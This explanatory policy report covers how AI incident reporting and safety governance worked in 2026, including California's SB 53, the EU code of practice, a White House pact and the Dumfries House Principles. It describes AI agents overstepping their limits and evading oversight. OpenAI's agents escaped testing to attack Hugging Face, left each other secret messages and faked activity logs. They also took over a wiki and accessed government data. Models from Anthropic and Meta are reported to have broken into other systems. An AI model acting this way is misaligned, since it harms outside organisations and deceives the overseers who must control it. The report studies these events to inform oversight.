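At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED reports that the attack didn't qualify because it wasn't known to have killed or injured anyone or caused catastrophic damage, and because it began in a safety evaluation, which the law excludes.

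Whether the evaluation exclusion applies is less clear than the lack of injuries. The statute applies the exclusion only to deception, and only when the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. According to Mission Local's account of the outside investigation, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Someone could therefore argue that this was deception and that the exclusion does not cover it.

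The state would still have had to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Officials could reasonably disagree about that, because the agents attacked a real company but seem to have been trying to do well on a test. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, but that didn't settle the point.

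In California, large developers must also send the office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Developers might mention an escape in a summary, but the law doesn't require them to list incidents below the reporting threshold.

The EU code seems to fit the attack better, because its category for cybersecurity breaches doesn't require an injury. But it isn't obvious how the reporting duty applies to a research model the company never released in Europe. The Commission also couldn't fine anyone under the relevant chapter until 2 August. Reports to the AI Office are confidential, so outsiders can't normally check whether a developer filed one.

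### What the outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigate the attack. They reported in late August that around 1,200 agents had found an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. SB 53 would have made far less public even if the attack had been reportable, because the yearly summaries won't identify companies.

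But OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. Mission Local reports that it covered only 26 June to 13 July, although the company had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The reviewers could describe what the agents did, but they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. They therefore could not judge whether OpenAI should have stopped the agents sooner.

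OpenAI could have refused to let them in, so they had little power to demand broader terms. A compulsory investigation could cover more, but California's experience suggests that legal power doesn't guarantee cooperation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI told NPR that it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

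### Incidents that took longer to emerge

Hugging Face could warn the public quickly because its own staff had caught the intruder. Other incidents took longer to become public. In May, OpenAI's agents took over a little-used German wiki for software developers and left roughly 17,000 posts there. Independent researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history and published their findings on 4 September. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it hadn't publicly disclosed the incident.

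The state's complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. In October, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had notified affected organisations, but that doesn't establish how soon Australia heard. If OpenAI knew about the access in June, a prompt warning could have led the company and others to check their testing environments before the attack on Hugging Face.

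An organisation that doesn't notice an intrusion depends on someone else to tell it. Even if the incident had met SB 53's reporting threshold, the law wouldn't have required OpenAI to tell Australia, because ordinary reports under the law go to a Californian office. That office may pass them to the federal government and state agencies, but the law doesn't mention foreign governments.

Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* found that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed escapes weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. SB 53 didn't cover those incidents either, according to Mission Local.

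### OpenAI's proposal to widen SB 53

On 21 August, OpenAI called for California to strengthen the law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger protection against models that evade a company's internal security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

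The proposal addresses a problem exposed that summer, that developers can't report escapes they haven't noticed. The state says OpenAI learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it. But the passage Engadget quotes covers only monitoring and doesn't mention lowering the reporting threshold. If legislators required monitoring without changing the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect another attack like the one on Hugging Face and still have no duty to report it.

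OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive. It said its new safeguards had required substantial engineering work and caused great cost and delay. A wider law would impose similar costs on its rivals. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, says such requirements could form a "moat" around established companies but might also be necessary.

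That concern is weaker if the new duties apply only to large developers, as SB 53's heaviest duties do. OpenAI's direct rivals could afford the monitoring, and most start-ups would be exempt. The concern would be more serious if California extended the duties to smaller developers, which might have to hire specialist staff before they had much income.

### Whether the duties changed voluntary disclosure

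California has not published a count of the incident reports it has received. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a confidential portal for developers and the public, but gives no figures. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" and that no developer had met the threshold for an incident report when the law passed.

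The only large official number comes from the Attorney General's investigation, in which OpenAI said it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. Many of these incidents may have been minor, and they weren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The Attorney General learned of them by asking after a scandal, not through the incident reports that SB 53 requires.

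The best-supported conclusion is that California's reporting duty missed the most important incidents in its first year. The case that it displaced voluntary disclosure is much weaker. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no framework at OpenAI for reporting serious incidents, so the law had little to replace. Public disclosures became more common in 2026.

More disclosures don't necessarily mean greater openness, however. Suppose a hypothetical developer had four escapes in 2025 and disclosed two, then had 80 in 2026 and disclosed ten. Its disclosures would have risen fivefold, while the share it disclosed fell from a half to an eighth. Nobody outside the companies has the totals needed to calculate the real share.

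The law may have improved how companies prepare for incidents internally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists investigations of "serious incidents or critical safety incidents", terms used in EU and California law, among its sources for assessing risk. This is more likely compliance than voluntary effort, but a company that investigates incidents for a regulator may have more findings it could choose to publish.

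OpenAI took its clearest voluntary step on 16 September, when it published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to lean towards transparency even when an incident's significance was uncertain. By then, researchers had exposed the wiki episode, the Attorney General had announced an investigation and legislators were calling for stricter rules. Those pressures explain the timing better than the reporting duty, which had been in force since January and covered none of the incidents in question. OpenAI may have hoped to head off a stricter law or to regain trust.

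Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state's first yearly summary may not show whether the government does. A summary with no incidents could mean that none met the reporting threshold, that developers failed to notice some that did, or that developers broke the law by not reporting them. Legislators could tell which only with information from outside the reports, such as an audit of developers' internal incident records.

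## The same AI developers under mandatory and voluntary regimes

The largest AI developers face binding rules in the EU and California, while the US federal government and the UK mostly rely on voluntary commitments. According to Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026), companies that signed a non-binding White House pledge can be fined for breaking EU rules.

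Developers release the same models almost everywhere and report to the EU's AI Office largely in confidence, so outsiders can only compare what each developer has published and signed.

| Developer | First safety policy | EU Code of Practice | 2023 White House and 2024 Seoul commitments | White House pact, September 2026 | Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | In full | Both | Signed | Supporter |
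| OpenAI | December 2023 | In full | Both | Signed | Supporter |
| Google | May 2024 | In full | Both | Signed | Supporter |
| Amazon | February 2025 | In full | Both | No | Supporter |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | In full | Both | No | Supporter |
| Meta | February 2025 | No | Both | Signed | Not named |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | Safety chapter only | Seoul only | Signed | Not named |
| Nvidia | Early 2025 | No | Both | Signed | Supporter |
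| Mistral AI | None counted by METR in late 2025 | In full | Seoul only | No | Not named |

The third column lists the signatories named in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as of September 2026. The last column shows which companies news reports name as supporters of the Dumfries House Principles, because it is unclear whether any company formally signed them.

The EU code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show compliance with the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties another way. Meta did not sign any of the chapters. TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* quotes Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, who complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The Act still applies to Meta, which could do the same safety work as signatories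 do and document it differently, so a company's refusal to sign is poor evidence that it does less safety work.

Companies that don't sign the EU code of practice lose the legal certainty that signatories get, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) reports that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

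Large developers have also remained signatories to the code. Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories. The Commission's list had shrunk to 21 by September 2026, not counting xAI, but still included every large developer that Kroet named.

### Who acted before the law required it

All eight American developers in the table published some kind of safety policy before the EU's duties began in August 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did so before the Seoul summit. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs around the deadline they accepted in Seoul. These companies didn't need a legal duty to make them publish, though the prospect of one may have helped, since the EU had adopted the AI Act in 2024.

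xAI and Mistral were slower. xAI published only a draft in February 2025 and finished it in August, the month the EU's duties began. Mistral also made the Seoul commitments, but it wasn't in METR's late-2025 count of published policies. Mistral did sign the EU code in full, so the law may have obtained a commitment that the earlier promise had not. Neither case is strong evidence, because a company can also finish a late document for reasons of its own.

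Some developers go beyond their legal duties. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed outside evaluators, which no law yet requires, and Anthropic keeps a voluntary safety policy alongside its compliance document. Signing the EU code doesn't predict well which developers will do more than the law requires. Microsoft signed the code in full but cut its policy reviews to the legal minimum in February 2026. Of the developers Zhu studied, Meta added the most new promises to its safety policy in 2026 despite refusing to sign, though some of those promises may only repeat legal requirements.

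Nine companies are too few for a statistical comparison. Five of the six that signed the code in full had already published a safety policy, as had all three of the others. Mistral was the only one that had not, so the difference between the two groups comes from a single company.

The incidents of 2026 also make it hard to isolate the effect of any law. The attack on Hugging Face became public just over two weeks before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can now request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines. A developer that improved its testing that autumn may have been responding to the attack, the new powers or both. Anthropic and OpenAI made their promises about embedded evaluators only after each disclosed that its models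 had broken into other organisations' systems.

### The White House pact of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page pact. The signed document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The White House called it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The second name matches an order Trump signed the same day telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

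Each company made four commitments:

1. Monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they don't hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
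4. Give an independent committee of the board responsibility for overseeing this work and receiving the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law.

Trump called the pact "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company for breaking a public promise, but Trump didn't mention the commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. State attorneys general could also sue under state deception laws, but they would have to prove that a company's controls weren't "robust", a word the pact doesn't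 define.

The federal government can also pressure developers without suing them. In June 2026, it used export controls to block foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, according to CSIS. A company may therefore keep a legally unenforceable promise because it wants to stay on good terms with the White House. The Cato Institute objects that this leaves companies guessing what the government will punish and how.

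On 3 December, officials met the companies and set the first deadlines, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December, each company should form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards and aim to hold its board committee's first meeting. LaCasse notes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed these dates.

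If all six companies hire auditors on time, they will do so a year before Illinois's audit requirement begins. The pact also covers break-ins by models in which nobody is injured, which California's incident reports mostly leave out. But the four commitments don't include publishing the auditor's findings, so outsiders may be unable to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. The companies may be preparing for Illinois's requirement or hoping to prevent a federal law.

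Meta and xAI signed the pact after rejecting all or part of the EU code. This fits the suspicion that some companies prefer promises nobody can enforce, but the two documents also differ greatly in content. Amazon and Microsoft signed the code but not the pact, perhaps only because the White House didn't invite them.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The UK's latest voluntary agreement is even less specific. After King Charles III met AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, led confidential talks on shared principles and published ten on 4 December. They call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and always under human control, according to Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) says the principles aren't meant to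 prescribe a regulatory system.

LaCasse, citing the BBC, names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the signatories. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that the companies helped write the principles but that none formally signed them. Whether they signed makes little practical difference, because the principles require no reports and carry no penalties.

The principles could matter more as a starting point for governments. Under them, limits on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems should require international agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, to ratify a global AI agreement in November 2027. The companies' support might make such limits easier to include, though endorsing a general principle is much easier than endorsing a treaty with inspections.

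### The dispute over federal pre-emption

In 2025, Congress considered pre-empting state AI laws, which means overriding them with federal law, through a ten-year ban, but dropped the proposal. President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. An executive order can't repeal state laws, so he told federal agencies to pressure states instead. According to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework"*, the Justice Department was to challenge state AI laws in court, while the Commerce Department was to identify "onerous" ones and deny some broadband funding to states that had them. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.

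Trump argued that companies couldn't operate in the United States if they needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states", as quoted in FedScoop's *Trump signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI*. His adviser David Sacks pointed to more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures. In March 2025, Google had already asked for federal pre-emption of state laws on the most capable models, according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*.

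The version of this argument most relevant to safety work is that differing laws move safety staff from testing models to filling in forms. Trump and Sacks were talking about investment and competition with China, not safety staff, and there are no public figures on how many safety employees now work on compliance.

The number of staff a developer needs to comply with several state laws depends on how much the laws overlap. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has 100 safety employees. Complying with the first state law takes four of them, and each further law takes one more because most of the documents can be reused. Complying with three state laws then takes six people, and replacing those laws with one similar federal law would free only two. If all 50 states had their own law, compliance would take 53 people, and a single federal law would free 49.

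Developers now face something much closer to three state laws than to 50, and the three largely overlap. CSIS discusses only two similar bills pending in other states, Michigan and Massachusetts. Most of the bills Sacks counted concern other uses of AI. Illinois's yearly audit will add real work, but it will also provide outside scrutiny that the other states don't require. Even if the state laws were pre-empted, most of the companies in the table would still have to meet the EU's requirements.

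A federal law could keep the state laws' requirements and remove only the duplication. If Congress overrode the state laws without setting its own rules, it would remove the legal minimum along with the paperwork. CSIS argues that Congress should learn from the states' experiments instead of treating them as an obstacle.

### Whether voluntary rules adapt faster

Supporters of voluntary rules also argue that governments can't update laws quickly enough. The White House pact lends this argument some support. Companies signed it about 11 weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and it directly addresses models that hack other systems, while California still hadn't amended SB 53 by early December. Congress is even slower. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technical progress had made the proposals in an earlier House AI report obsolete.

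But the pact's first deadlines come more than five months after the attack, and a promise can also weaken quickly. In May 2026, Trump was about to sign an order asking developers to give the government up to 90 days to test their most powerful models before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026), citing reporting by Semafor, says Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks called him to object, and he cancelled the signing ceremony hours before its scheduled start.

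The order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days. It also rules out using the testing scheme to create a compulsory licence, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). OpenAI had supported the earlier version, so not all developers want the weakest possible rules. But a few powerful opponents can weaken a voluntary scheme for everyone.

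Flexible rules can also leave out smaller companies. The Cato Institute, which broadly supports the pact, points out that it wouldn't bind a new developer and that smaller developers had no say in writing it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported similar complaints after officials met the largest developers in August.

Laws can also be flexible. The EU leaves much of the detail to its code of practice, and SB 53 lets developers change their own policies. The table can't show which approach adapts best, because the new safety promises of late 2026 followed the same alarming incidents, regardless of which government asked for them.

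### Whether rivals undercut careful companies

In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the act, argues that only enforceable minimum standards can stop competition from shortening AI companies' tests. He describes a company that spends six months testing a model while its rival spends three and launches first. The careful company loses customers, so it cuts its next test to three months, and later tests to two and then one. Bores says New York's cybersecurity laws have stopped a similar race among banks without driving them out of the state.

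Some promises appear to have lapsed. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel 2026) reports that OpenAI publicly committed 20% of its computing power to a safety team but gave the team only 1% to 2%. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, citing competition as a reason. But the first three companies to publish safety policies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are still among the leading developers. If safety policies were a serious commercial handicap, at least one of them might have fallen behind. Perhaps none did because publishing a policy is a small burden compared with months of extra testing.

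The current laws would do little to prevent the race Bores describes. His bill originally barred developers from releasing a model if their own tests showed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. California's SB 53, which New York's amended act largely follows, has no such ban, so the company in his example could still test for three months, as long as its published policy didn't commit it to six. SB 53 also didn't stop Anthropic from weakening its promise to pause.

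Some supporters of regulation therefore want government to be able to stop a release. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed Trump's June order but said that "voluntary frameworks are not enough" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*). None of the four main AI laws has been in force long enough to show whether a credible threat to stop a release would prevent undercutting.

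### Tax credits, procurement and prizes

Governments could also reward safety work instead of requiring it. Arbel, a law professor, proposes tax credits for safety research, tax cuts for customers who buy certified AI systems, priority in government purchasing, and a presidential medal for safety breakthroughs. He argues that these rewards are politically easier than mandates and could help governments learn what a sensible mandate should require.

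Arbel models the research credit on the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded companies for developing medicines for rare diseases. Large drug companies could already afford this research, so the reward mainly changed which research they chose. Arbel thinks AI developers would respond similarly.

A credit can also pay for work that a company would have done anyway. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on safety, and a 20% credit leads it to spend $110 million. If the credit covers all safety spending, the government pays $22 million for $10 million of extra work. If it covers only the increase, the government pays $2 million. Either way, officials have to decide what counts as safety research. Arbel accepts that this is difficult because many safety tests mostly measure a model's general ability, but he thinks few developers would cheat for a modest credit because they already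 have strong reasons to improve their models' abilities.

The evidence for prizes is weaker than it appears. Arbel cites an estimate that the Baldrige award for business quality produced benefits worth 820 times its cost, but NIST, which runs the award, commissioned that estimate. He also notes that workplaces in a US voluntary safety programme have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. Those workplaces may have been safer before they joined, since the programme requires high standards.

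No developer in the table has yet received rewards like these. The closest example is the EU code, which six of the nine companies signed in full. Signatories expect lighter treatment from regulators, but that reward works only because the code is backed by law. Government purchasing would probably influence Amazon and Microsoft, which sell cloud services to federal agencies, more than Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising. The government could also use its purchasing to punish companies it dislikes. Arbel uses Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War to show how much federal purchasing can matter, while the Cato Institute sees the same dispute as a warning about giving officials too much discretion.
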